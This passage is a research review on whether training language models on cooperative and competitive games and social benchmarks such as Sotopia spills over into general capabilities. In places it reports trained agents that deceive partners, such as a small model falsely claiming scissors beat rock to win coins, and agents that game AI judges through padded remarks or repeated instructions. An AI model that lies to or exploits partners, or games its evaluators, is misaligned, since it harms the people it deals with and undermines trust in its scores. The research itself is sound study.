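A year before SPIRAL, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried self-play with a game called Adversarial Taboo in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it in conversation before the attacker does. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it before saying it by accident. This game is also zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss.

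Cheng and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B. Because the models couldn't follow the rules reliably at first, they began by imitating the winners of GPT-4's games against itself. Each model then went through three rounds of playing itself on a list of up to 50,000 common words and learning only from the winning side. The training also included ordinary examples of instructions and answers, so that the models wouldn't lose their general language ability. The scores below are geometric means over eight benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and general knowledge.

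| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After imitating GPT-4's games | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| After imitation and more ordinary examples | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| After imitation and three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

The third row is the important baseline because it replaces self-play with ordinary training. Self-play added 1.4 points to LLaMA's score and about 1 point to Baichuan's over this baseline. For both models, more than half of the total gain came from copying a stronger model and training on more ordinary examples. Baichuan's score on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge, fell from 59.0 to 57.8.

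Cheng and colleagues warned that they hadn't studied whether the models had also learned to cheat or bluff. A game that rewards tricking the other player into saying a word seems a poor way to teach cooperation, even if it improves reasoning.

### What carries over from games to mathematics

Liu and colleagues think the models learned reasoning habits that are useful in both games and math. In Kuhn poker, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet should fold, because calling is certain to lose 2 chips and folding loses only 1. The trained model worked through such choices case by case, and it solved an equation the same way, by trying *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

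Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for three habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, expected-value calculation in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions. The researchers call these figures transfer rates, but the figures only show how common each habit was in the games and in the solutions. The habits and the mathematics scores could both have improved for some reason other than transfer.

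*Stratagem* is a better test because it changes the habits directly. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the reasoning in a sample of games, with high grades for listing the cases and computing the expected value of each, and low grades for reasoning like "King beats Queen". They multiplied the game reward by this grade, so that wins through abstract reasoning counted for more. The average rose from 37.5 with plain SPIRAL to 40.8, and to 43.3 when they also rewarded reasoning that developed from one turn to the next. This supports the explanation based on habits, although GPT-4's grades also provided teaching that plain self-play lacks. Feng and colleagues were in effect trying to maximise capabilities spillover, and they partly succeeded.

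Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the improvement. The SPIRAL model wrote about 4,100 tokens (word fragments) per move before training and about 2,000 afterwards, while its scores rose. Some reasoning is necessary, though. When Liu and colleagues removed the separate running averages for each side, the model gradually stopped reasoning and gave only its moves. Its mathematics score then fell from 35% to 12%.

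The transfer also occurs when training involves no other player to understand or bargain with. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a 7B model trained only on logic puzzles. On a hard set of mathematics problems, the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. In *Play to Generalize* (2025), reinforcement learning on simple visual games such as Snake also improved mathematics, but imitating examples from Snake lowered the model's mathematics score by 9.7% and its geometry score by 12.7%. The most likely common factor is reinforcement learning on problems that require several steps of reasoning and have a clear right or wrong outcome.

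### Do cooperative games transfer less?

Only one of SPIRAL's three games, Simple Negotiation, involves much social interaction, and SPIRAL's training turns it from a mixed-motive game into a zero-sum one. Trades can benefit both players because they value the resources differently, but the reward depends only on who wins. If the winner is the player whose holdings rise more in value, a trade that adds 10 to both sides is a draw, the same result as making no trade. A trade that adds 2 to one side and takes 1 from the other is a win for the first side.

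Liu's and Feng's groups also trained models on one game at a time, so the games can be compared. The second column averages Feng and colleagues' scores for their own method on the same eight benchmarks.

| Qwen3-4B-Base trained on | Liu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.0 | 33.1 |
| Simple Negotiation | 40.0 | 40.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.3 | 40.7 |
| Kuhn poker | 43.4 | 42.0 |
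| All three | 44.5 | 43.3 |

Negotiation narrowly came last in both experiments but still produced most of the gain. In SPIRAL, adding it to the other two games raised the average from 41.3 to 44.5. But poker alone did better than poker and tic-tac-toe together, so small differences between combinations of games are hard to interpret. The model trained only on negotiation also did better than the models trained only on poker or only on tic-tac-toe at Truth and Deception, a game it had never seen in which one player tries to mislead the other. This result is more relevant to whether cooperation can be separated from deception than to whether cooperation can be separated from general ability.

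Cheng and colleagues compared Adversarial Taboo with two non-adversarial guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. After self-play on these, LLaMA scored 47.8 and 48.8, both below the untrained model's 49.2. This is the closest thing to evidence that competitive games improve general ability more than non-competitive ones, but the games also differ in other ways. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Guess My City covers too few topics. In Twenty Questions, the imitation stage caused the drop, lowering the score to 46.4 before self-play recovered some of the loss.

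A fairer comparison would keep the game the same and change only the players' objective. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) provides such a setting with Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game whose objective can be fully cooperative, strictly competitive or anything in between. Self-play multiplied the models' scores by 14 to 17, and the trained models scored 2.5 to 6 times as high as the untrained ones when they played with people. These gains are in the game itself. Testing the same models on general reasoning would show whether training with cooperative goals improves it less than training with competitive ones.

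*MARSHAL* (2025) includes a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi, as well as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. The experimenters trained one 4B model on each game and another on all three. Their main test put these models in systems where several agents debate or work together on mathematics and general questions. Better results there could come from better individual reasoning or better teamwork, and a funder would want to know which. Testing each model alone as well would separate the two.

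Other recent work trains models specifically to negotiate. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30B model trained in bargaining won more than double the surplus of much stronger general models, including GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting. Bargaining skill therefore doesn't simply follow general ability, and training can change the balance between them, which counts against the critics' claim that research leaves it unchanged. But the model learned to win more of the surplus for itself, which is not the same as finding deals that leave both sides better off.

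Negotiation is also an awkward way to teach general reasoning. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists three difficulties that mathematics and coding tasks don't have: the conversation grows longer with every round, the opponent's behaviour keeps changing, and the reward has to penalise bad deals as well as badly formed messages. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers one cooperative and one competitive task, records whole games before training on them, because updating the model during long conversations is inefficient. A company that only wanted better reasoning would have little reason to take on these difficulties when mathematics problems are simpler to use.

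### Compared with training on mathematics and code

Companies already use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The important comparison is therefore between training on games and training on mathematics and code, given equal computing power. If games don't improve general reasoning more, a cooperation project that publishes a game-training method gives developers little that is new.

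Liu and colleagues made part of this comparison in an appendix. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a standard set of 12,000 mathematics problems, on the three games, and on one followed by the other, in both orders.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0 |
| Games | 44.5 |
| Mathematics | 46.0 |
| Games, then mathematics | 46.5 |
| Mathematics, then games | 48.1 |

Mathematics training did slightly better than game training. It had an advantage because six of the eight benchmarks are mathematical, but the averages on the other two were also close, at 50.3 for mathematics and 49.3 for games. Adding games after mathematics gained another 2.1 points, but without a model that spent the second stage on more mathematics, it is unclear whether the gain came from the games or the extra training. Liu and colleagues also don't say whether the mathematics and game runs used equal computing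 power.

The closest attempt at a controlled comparison is *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), which trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems, using the same training recipe each time. It then tested every copy on the same 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks. The untrained model scored 56.0%, the copy trained on code 59.0%, the one trained on mathematics 62.3% and the one trained on games 63.5%. The copy trained on games beat the one trained on mathematics by 1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 2.0.

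This result is less favourable to games than it looks. With 1,024 attempts in each of 100 updates, the mathematics copy tried every problem about 1,000 times, while the games can generate new positions each time. Developers train on many thousands of problems, and a wider selection would probably have helped the mathematics copy. Reasoning Gym also includes its own puzzles and games. The changes on MathArena (mathematics competitions) and SWE-bench (real software problems) were inconclusive.

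Although the recipe was the same, the games probably also used much more computing power per update than mathematics problems. Before training, the model took an average of 73 turns and about 2 million tokens to finish a game, counting the text it reread at each turn, while a mathematics problem usually needs a single answer. All the games in *GlyphBench* are single-player, so they can't provide evidence about cooperation.

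Ordinary mathematics training can also improve performance in other subjects. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models that were good at mathematics. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains over to other subjects much better than those trained by imitation, even when all the training problems were mathematical. Developers can therefore get much the same kind of general benefit without working on cooperative AI.

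Nobody seems to have run a fully controlled experiment with a cooperative or mixed-motive game. It would add a third copy to the two-copy test described earlier, trained on a competitive version of the same game, and the comparison copy would train on a large and varied set of mathematics and coding problems. All three copies would start from a model that has already had a company's normal training, and would use the same number of GPU-hours. The experimenters would also need to test how well each copy cooperates with unfamiliar partners. SPIRAL leaves out that last test, so its gain in general ability can't be compared with any gain in cooperation.

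On the present evidence, a company that already trains its models on mathematics and code would gain little general ability by switching to games. Publishing a method for training on games would therefore probably do little to advance general capabilities, at least for models of the size tested in these experiments (4B to 13B). The strongest reason for doubt is that good mathematics and code problems may run out, while self-play produces new games without limit. Liu and colleagues present this as one of SPIRAL's main advantages, but they also found that the gains levelled off during long training runs, so more simple games alone won't produce endless improvement. Harder and more varied games might, and cooperation researchers are among the people who design them.

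## Do cooperation benchmarks become training targets?

Cooperation researchers often publish their games as benchmarks for testing agents, but anyone who downloads a benchmark that scores agents automatically can also train on it. An interactive benchmark supplies what reinforcement learning needs, which is situations to act in, something that responds to the agent, and a score that can serve as the reward. For example, *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing test of social skills to generate training data and provide feedback.

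Training on a cooperation benchmark causes capabilities spillover only if high scores require general skills, the training improves those skills, and a developer of large models does the training. A benchmark can also contribute to spillover indirectly, if methods developed for it are used in more general work or researchers it attracts move on to such work.

### Hanabi, Melting Pot and Diplomacy

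Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards, was a training environment from the start. In 2019, researchers at Google Brain, DeepMind and elsewhere proposed it as a challenge for AI and released software for training agents to play it. Agents that practised together soon averaged about 24 points out of 25 in two-player games, but many did very badly with partners trained separately. One pair might have learned that a hint about red means "play your newest card", and another that it means "discard your oldest".

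*A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes cooperation with unfamiliar partners as one of the field's main challenges, with a core difficulty being to expose agents to enough different behaviour during training. The Hanabi agents were neural networks trained from scratch on Hanabi alone, so their skill was narrow. Some could not even cooperate with other good Hanabi players.

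DeepMind's Melting Pot (2021) addressed this problem by testing agents with partners they had never met in training. It is a collection of small games on a two-dimensional grid, such as harvesting apples that regrow only if the players leave some behind. Researchers could still train agents in the games, so the method protected only the test. Spillover into general capabilities was unlikely mainly because the agents were small networks without language, and skill at harvesting apples on a grid is of little use elsewhere.

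Diplomacy comes closer to general ability. Seven players compete for territory, negotiating in private and then all moving at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model trained on messages from tens of thousands of human games with a planning program that predicted everyone's moves and chose Cicero's own. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. The skill was still narrow, because the planning program could only choose among legal Diplomacy moves.

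Cicero may have had a larger effect through the people who worked on it. Noam Brown, one of its lead researchers, joined OpenAI in 2023 to make game-playing methods like Cicero's more general, and later contributed to the reasoning model o1. If ideas from Cicero helped with o1, they advanced general capabilities far more than Cicero itself did. But Brown had already built champion poker programs, which have little to do with cooperation, and he might well have done the same work at OpenAI without having worked on Diplomacy.

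*Welfare Diplomacy* changes the incentives of the board game Diplomacy. Each year, players earn a point for every territory they hold beyond their number of military units, so a player with five territories earns 2 points with three units and 5 with none. Nobody wins outright, so everyone can do well if they all disarm. The paper tested prompted language models without training them on the game, and the game doesn't seem to have become a common training environment since. It has probably had no effect on general ability and little on how well agents cooperate.

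### Sotopia

Researchers have trained models on Sotopia far more than on *Welfare Diplomacy*. *SOTOPIA* (2023), from Carnegie Mellon University, introduced simulated conversations between two characters with private goals. For example, one character may want to sell apples at $2.00 a pound to another who wants to pay $1.50. A language model scores each side on seven dimensions, including how well it achieved its goal, what happened to the relationship, and whether it kept its secrets. The original paper presented Sotopia as a platform for both evaluating and improving social intelligence.

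Within six months, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) had used it for training in *SOTOPIA-π*. They had GPT-4 invent new scenarios and play both characters, then trained Mistral-7B on the conversations that GPT-4 rated highly. They also trained Mistral-7B on its own best conversations, both with and without first training it on GPT-4's. Unusually, they tested general ability too, using MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4 assigned the goal scores below, which run from 0 to 10 and cover all 90 of Sotopia's scenarios.

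| Model | Goal score | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 5.07 | 49.21 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 5.83 | 43.46 |
| Trained to imitate GPT-4 | 7.27 | 47.48 |
| Both, imitation first | 7.62 | 48.57 |

The best model matched GPT-4's goal score of 7.62, while its MMLU score was slightly lower than before training. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that social ability may be independent of the ability to answer questions. This is the most direct evidence that a model can be trained on a cooperation benchmark without raising its general ability. But MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which nobody would expect training on social conversations to improve, and it is a poor measure of planning or carrying out long tasks. Most of the gain also came from imitation, which carries over to other subjects less well than reinforcement learning does.

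The social gain was smaller than GPT-4's ratings suggested. On the 14 hardest scenarios, GPT-4 rated the trained model 5.71 and itself 5.89, while human judges rated them 4.29 and 5.25.

Later groups switched to reinforcement learning. *SAVOIR* (2026) lists four earlier training methods tested on Sotopia and adds its own. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), one of the four, calls Sotopia the field's most authoritative benchmark and notes that several earlier methods were validated only on it. When a benchmark is both the training target and the only test, a higher score may mean that the model is better at interacting with people or only better at Sotopia.

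*Sotopia-RL* shows how a score for a whole conversation becomes a training signal. After each conversation, GPT-4o estimates how much each remark contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the method multiplies that share by the final score:

reward for a remark = conversation score × share of the credit

If the conversation scored 8 and a remark's share is 0.5, the remark's reward is 4. A second model learns to predict these rewards from the conversation so far, and the agent then trains on the predictions. Yu and colleagues combined rewards for achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining information. Their 7B model scored 7.17 on the hardest scenarios, against 6.97 for GPT-4o. Across all the scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42 and their model scored 8.31.

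Yu and colleagues argued that the model was not simply exploiting the judge, because its advantage held up with five judges and five partners. People also rated it above the *SOTOPIA-π* method, by 5.89 to 5.41, though the gap was about twice as large in GPT-4o's ratings. The model's remarks averaged 77 words, compared with 37 for a model that had only imitated GPT-4o, and the extra length may have helped with the AI judges. It also gave away more secrets, perhaps because the rewards encouraged exchanging information.

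The closest thing to a general-ability test in *Sotopia-RL* is a safety check, in which the trained model answered 86% of everyday moral questions from ETHICS correctly, the same as the imitation-only model. Ren and colleagues found that ETHICS scores closely track general capability, so a large general gain would probably have raised the score, though a small one might not have.

*SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the skill extends beyond Sotopia. The study trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding individual remarks as well as final results. Goal scores rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four benchmarks. One of these, AgentSense, draws its scenarios from film and television scripts, so the models had learned something about social conversation in general. But the best of the four averaged 59.6% on the *SOTOPIA-π*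 scenarios, while GPT-5.5, a much larger commercial model used for comparison, averaged 69.0%. A company with a model like GPT-5.5 would gain little from copying one of these small models, though it might gain something by applying the training method to its own model.

The skill is also only partly cooperative. An agent's goal score measures how far it achieves its own goal, and Yu and colleagues note that a misleading claim can help an agent in a negotiation. *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some reassurance. After one model was trained to play every character in a conversation, it scored higher than the untrained model on seeking compromise and mutual benefit, which the training had not rewarded directly. In the apple example, the seller offered $1.80 a pound for a bulk order and promised to arrange delivery. The same method also improved deception. In Werewolf,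 a party game in which a few players hide their identity, training raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%.

Jiang and colleagues' experiments give another reason a company might prefer mathematics problems for general training. When the models learned only from the final score, they began repeating the game's instructions and mixing languages, because even a nonsensical remark earned credit if its side won. The researchers needed a stronger model, GPT-5, to check every remark, and still had to stop training early when the problem became severe.

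Companies are nevertheless interested in social skill. Microsoft researchers co-wrote *One Model, All Roles*, and Alibaba researchers co-wrote Wang, Chong and colleagues' *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026). In that paper, a 7B model that plans a strategy before each remark beat GPT-4o's goal score by 7.32%. The paper also raises the question of whether such agents learn social reasoning or just find phrases that raise the score. On the available evidence, training on Sotopia teaches a real but fairly narrow skill at social conversation. MMLU and ETHICS don't test whether reinforcement learning on Sotopia also makes agents better at other long tasks, so that question is still open.

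### The Concordia contest

Contestants in the 2024 Concordia contest, sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind, submitted only scaffolding. This is code that surrounds a language model and gives it, for example, a memory or a way to do calculations. Every entry used the same unchanged model, Gemma 2 9B. The 197 participants formed 25 teams, and their agents haggled over fruit prices, decided whether to join a strike, and negotiated an alliance between villages threatened by raiders.

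The contest could therefore produce better scaffolding but not a more capable model. Memory and calculation would help an agent with many other tasks, so some spillover was possible, but the results show little sign of general progress. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports an average score of 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational" agent.

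Several participants reported that their agents had done much better on the public practice scenarios than on the 14 hidden ones. That suggests the participants had fitted their code to the practice scenarios, as Hanabi agents fitted their play to their partners. The small model's limits also played a part, since it sometimes lost track of its task. The best agents differed from the baseline most in persuasion, which is as useful for selling or fraud as for making peace.

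### Design choices and their costs

Benchmark designers can make a test less useful for general training, but they usually give something up. One way is to score an agent's choice when extra ability doesn't help. In the supply-contract example, only an agent good at arithmetic could find the best of the three deals, worth 5 to each side. If the test lists each deal's value, any model that understands the list can find it. The designers could then add a fourth deal worth 7 to the agent and 1 to its partner. An agent trained on this test would learn which deal to choose but very little arithmetic, so cooperation researchers would be glad if companies used it as a training target.

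The drawback is that the test no longer shows whether an agent would find the good deal by itself. It also resembles the simple games that Tilli criticised because their results may not carry over to real situations. Concordia kept more of the complexity by giving every contestant the same model, but its results then apply only to that model.

Another choice is to match partners by ability, so that a strong agent can't score well merely by outplaying a weak one. In *SocialRL*, a stronger partner raised a model's score slightly more than training did. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B had a goal score of 33.5% when it talked to a copy of itself and 44.6% when it talked to the larger Qwen3.5-35B. Training raised its score with the copy to 43.3%.

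Matching agents with partners at their level makes scores easier to interpret, but it can also make the benchmark a better training environment. If designers release partners at every level, anyone can use them to give a learner the same steadily harder challenge as self-play. Designers could avoid this by testing each agent only with copies of itself, but the benchmark would then not test cooperation between separately trained agents, which is where the Hanabi agents failed.

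Keeping the test scenarios private protects the measurement, as Concordia's hidden scenarios did. It does less to prevent spillover, because people can still train on the public examples or make more. Wang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 write new Sotopia scenarios from only a list of social topics and a few sample tasks. Private tests also need a trusted organisation to run them, and outsiders can't check whether the questions are good.

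Researchers can also withhold their training code, but this probably slows others down very little. Jiang and colleagues built their system on a public training library, and Yu and colleagues found that models weaker than GPT-4o assigned similar credit to remarks, so a competent team could rebuild the method from its description. Withholding code also prevents useful checks. Feng and colleagues could check SPIRAL's gains only because its official code was public.

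Hammond and colleagues call for new evaluations of how models cooperate and of dangerous abilities that appear only when agents interact. Publishing no benchmark would avoid any direct spillover, but a funder would have to weigh that benefit against the failures that nobody would notice without one.

### One more environment among many

Developers already have so many training environments that one more may make little difference. *GlyphBench* alone provides 100 games. Jiang and colleagues cite several systems in which a model invents, solves and checks its own tasks. Their own method needs only a description of the characters, their goals, and the rules for ending and scoring a conversation.

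Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 environments, and each doubling of that number adds 2 points to the model's score on a test of general ability. One more environment of average quality would add about 0.003 points. Even if a cooperation benchmark were 20 times as useful as that, it would add only about 0.06 points.

This argument is strong for benchmarks like Sotopia, which resemble conversations that developers can easily generate. It is weaker for a benchmark that offers something scarce, such as a score that a model can't exploit. The trouble with Werewolf showed that such scores are hard to get. *CooperBench* has one, and its tasks resemble work that companies want agents to do, so it is a more likely training target than *Welfare Diplomacy*. But companies can build similar tasks from their own code, and they have good reason to do so whether or not anyone funds a public version.

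## Can AI be made more willing to cooperate without being made more capable?

Benchmarks such as Sotopia mostly teach social skills. Another approach is to change how a model uses the skills it already has. Hendrycks and Woodside recommended this in 2022 as a way to limit spillover, suggesting agents that help strangers, return help, and care whether others achieve their goals. They also thought that some of these traits would be of little use for collusion, because colluders help only members of their own group. Researchers have since trained similar dispositions into language models, which makes it possible to test the advice.

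### A weight on the partner's payoff

The simplest way to make an agent more willing to cooperate is to make it value its partner's payoff. Suppose it judges every outcome like this:

value = own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff

An agent with *w* = 0 is selfish, and one with *w* = 1 cares about its partner as much as itself. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, the outcomes then have these values for Row:

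| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3 + 3*w* | 5*w* |
| **Row defects** | 5 | 1 + *w* |

If Column cooperates, cooperating is at least as good for Row when 3 + 3*w* ≥ 5, or *w* ≥ 2/3. If Column defects, the condition is 5*w* ≥ 1 + *w*, or *w* ≥ 1/4. So when *w* is at least 2/3, Row cooperates whatever Column does. Each threshold is the amount Row gives up by cooperating divided by the amount Column gains, which is 2 divided by 3 if Column cooperates and 1 divided by 4 if Column defects.

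Between the thresholds, a partly altruistic agent exploits partners who cooperate and gives in to those who defect. At *w* = 0.5, defecting is worth 5 to the agent and cooperating 4.5 if its partner cooperates, but cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5 if its partner defects.

Changing *w* gives the agent no new knowledge, and it still reads the same table, makes the same predictions and does the same arithmetic, so there is no reason to expect it to become better at coding. But a selfish partner can now exploit it. If an agent with *w* = 1 meets a partner that always defects, the agent earns 0 every round and the partner earns 5. The agent prefers this to mutual defection because it values the first outcome at 5 and the second at only 2. The person it represents gets 0 per round, whereas a selfish agent would have earned them 1.

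Psychologists measure something like *w* in people with the Social Value Orientation test, which asks them to divide resources between themselves and others. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) put profiles based on such scores in language models' prompts. A prompt changes no parameters, so it can't raise general ability, but whoever writes the next prompt can remove the profile, whereas training is meant to make the disposition last.

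### Rewarding moral choices

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train Gemma2-2b, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their "utilitarian" reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, which is the case *w* = 1. Their "deontological" reward penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated. The model trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated almost unconditionally, as predicted in the table. Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn selfish play learned in earlier training.

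*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used imitation instead. The experimenters calculated what a self-interested agent and a morally motivated one would do in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. A fairly small set of examples was enough. Such data seems unlikely to teach GPT-4o anything else, since a short formula determines every answer.

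These methods take few resources, and anyone can read the values that the experimenters wrote into the reward. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* lists their weaknesses as simplicity, inflexibility and an inability to adapt. The evidence that these methods instil a general disposition is also weak. Tennant and colleagues found that the trained behaviour carried over to other two-player games but not when they swapped the labels for the two moves, so the model may have learned partly to prefer a label. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the training and test games were too similar to prove that the model had learned a moral principle.

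### Learning to return help

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to reward models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families for their own payoffs in three games, and every model became selfish. In one of the games, a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs used here, the models started above the selfish payoff of 1 per round and drifted down to it.

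If developers train agents to maximise their own side's results in mixed-motive settings, general progress in AI may make those agents less willing to cooperate, much as reasoning models often contributed less in the public goods game.

Piche and colleagues then used Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small neural networks. It is a form of "opponent shaping", in which an agent learns to behave in ways that steer other learning agents towards cooperation. After each game, the method gives every move a credit, and training makes moves with high credit more likely:

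credit = *A* + *W* × *P*

*A* is how much better the agent did after the move than in comparable games, and *P* is the same figure for its partner. *W* depends on how well the agent did in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting most. It works like the weight *w*, but rises and falls with experience.

Suppose the partner is cooperating, and cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3. Take these changes as *A* = −2 and *P* = 3. If the earlier rounds went well and *W* is 0.8, the credit for cooperating is −2 + 0.8 × 3 = 0.4, and the agent learns to cooperate more. If they went badly and *W* is −0.8, the credit is −2 − 0.8 × 3 = −4.4, and the agent learns to cooperate less. The agent needs to know its partner's payoffs only during training.

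In Trust-and-Split, the hardest of the three games, two players divide 10 coins in each of ten rounds. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange messages and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two honest players who always give all the coins to the one with the winning hand average 50 each per round. Two players who always ask for all the coins get 5 coins each and average 27.5.

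The experimenters trained Qwen-2.5-7B with three kinds of reward, eight times each. The table shows average payoffs per round.

| Trained on | With its own kind | With a selfish agent | Selfish agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff (selfish) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both payoffs (*w* = 1) | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained on the sum of payoffs did almost as well together as possible, but when they played selfish agents, they got less than selfish agents got from one another. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment were about 8 points less cooperative but much better protected against selfish agents. They weren't altruists, though, and when they played agents trained on the sum of payoffs, they got 44.9 while their partners got 37.1.

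The method is also fragile. Two of the eight training runs ended in selfish play, and when the experimenters tried another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs ended in malformed output. They tested only two-player games.

Piche and colleagues didn't test general ability, but one part of their method might help improve it. They judged each move by replaying the game several times with the same random events and comparing the results. This avoids training a separate model to estimate the value of each position, which is difficult with language models. Without this technique, the average payoff in Trust-and-Split was 27.0 instead of 41.3. A developer could use it for any long task whose random events can be replayed. The technique modestly extends a standard method, so the spillover to general capabilities is probably small, but research on dispositions can improve those capabilities through its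 training methods even if the disposition itself doesn't.

### Telling reciprocators from exploiters

Returning help takes little skill when agents can see what their partners did. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a constant defector, an agent that starts by cooperating and then copies its partner's last move earns 9 points, compared with 10 for an agent that always defects and 0 for one that always cooperates. Trust-and-Split also reveals both hands and both requests after each round, so an agent can punish a liar even if it didn't detect the lie at the time.

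In business, a late delivery may be bad luck or a deliberate breach. Suppose that half of an agent's partners return cooperation and half exploit it, and that the agent judges correctly which kind it faces with probability *q*. It cooperates only with partners it trusts. In the long run, it earns 3 per round from a reciprocator it trusts, 0 from an exploiter it trusts, and 1 from anyone it distrusts. Its average is

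½ × [3*q* + (1 − *q*)] + ½ × *q* = 0.5 + 1.5*q*

An agent that trusts everyone averages 1.5, so judging partners raises the average only if *q* is above 2/3. The average is 1.55 at *q* = 0.7 and 1.85 at *q* = 0.9. The better judge is more skilled at working out what other agents intend, but no more willing to cooperate, and that skill is one of those that critics expect to spill over into general capabilities.

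Piche and colleagues found that a small model could learn to exploit a more capable one. They trained a 7B model to maximize its own payoff against GPT-OSS-120B, a far larger model that did not learn during the experiment. The small model learned to claim that scissors beat rock and to demand the coins for that reason, and GPT-OSS-120B sometimes accepted. GPT-OSS-120B was running at low reasoning effort, and it reasoned about the arithmetic without considering that its partner might be lying. When the researchers instead trained a selfish agent against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, the selfish agent learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned it a higher payoff.

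A 7B model resisted exploitation where a 120B model didn't, so some protection against exploiters is evidently a narrow habit that a small model can learn. The game's disclosure rules did make it easier to learn. Punishing greed would be less useful in a single large deal, where the agent has to notice the trick before signing.

A commenter on *Cooperative AI* listed the ability to spot liars among the traits that help agents avoid conflict, and said AI systems would probably learn it by training alongside deceptive agents. The commenter thought developers should perhaps create such agents for this purpose.

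Information from others can partly replace judgement. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents shared gossip about one another, and the more they dealt with a greedy agent, the less they cooperated with it. Without gossip, they hardly cooperated.

The disposition to care whether others achieve their goals depends on skill in another way, because an agent has to know what those goals are before it can help. In a matrix game, the prompt lists the payoffs. In other settings, the agent has to infer others' goals, which is very close to working out what a user wants.

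### Spreading cooperation by persuasion

In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether one trained agent could make the agents around it more cooperative. They used the Red-Black Game, a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five agents. The members of each team argue, then vote on whether to cooperate or defect. Each team earns 3 if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 6 and the other loses 6. The stakes are higher in three of the ten rounds.

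The experimenters simulated 10,000 games with a larger model, Kimi-K2, and kept the responses in which it chose to cooperate and defended the choice on principle. They then trained Qwen3-14B to imitate those responses. When one trained agent joined four unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B, the share of rounds in which the team cooperated rose from 24.8% to 62.2%, and it reached 95.6% as they added more trained agents. Kimi-K2 raised cooperation less than the trained agents did in the same role, even when prompted to cooperate, so greater general ability doesn't explain the effect.

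The 2022 advice was to train a disposition, but this training also taught a skill. When the trained agent could only announce its vote, without arguing for it, the team cooperated in 38% of rounds. Most of the gain therefore came from persuasion, and Hsing and colleagues describe what the model learned as a persuasive skill. An agent with worse aims could use the same skill.

The training data also contained no reasoning about retaliation, so the trained agent argues for cooperating no matter what the other team does. Against a team that always defects, its teammates would lose 6 in an ordinary round if they followed its advice and 3 if they ignored it.

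### General ability before and after

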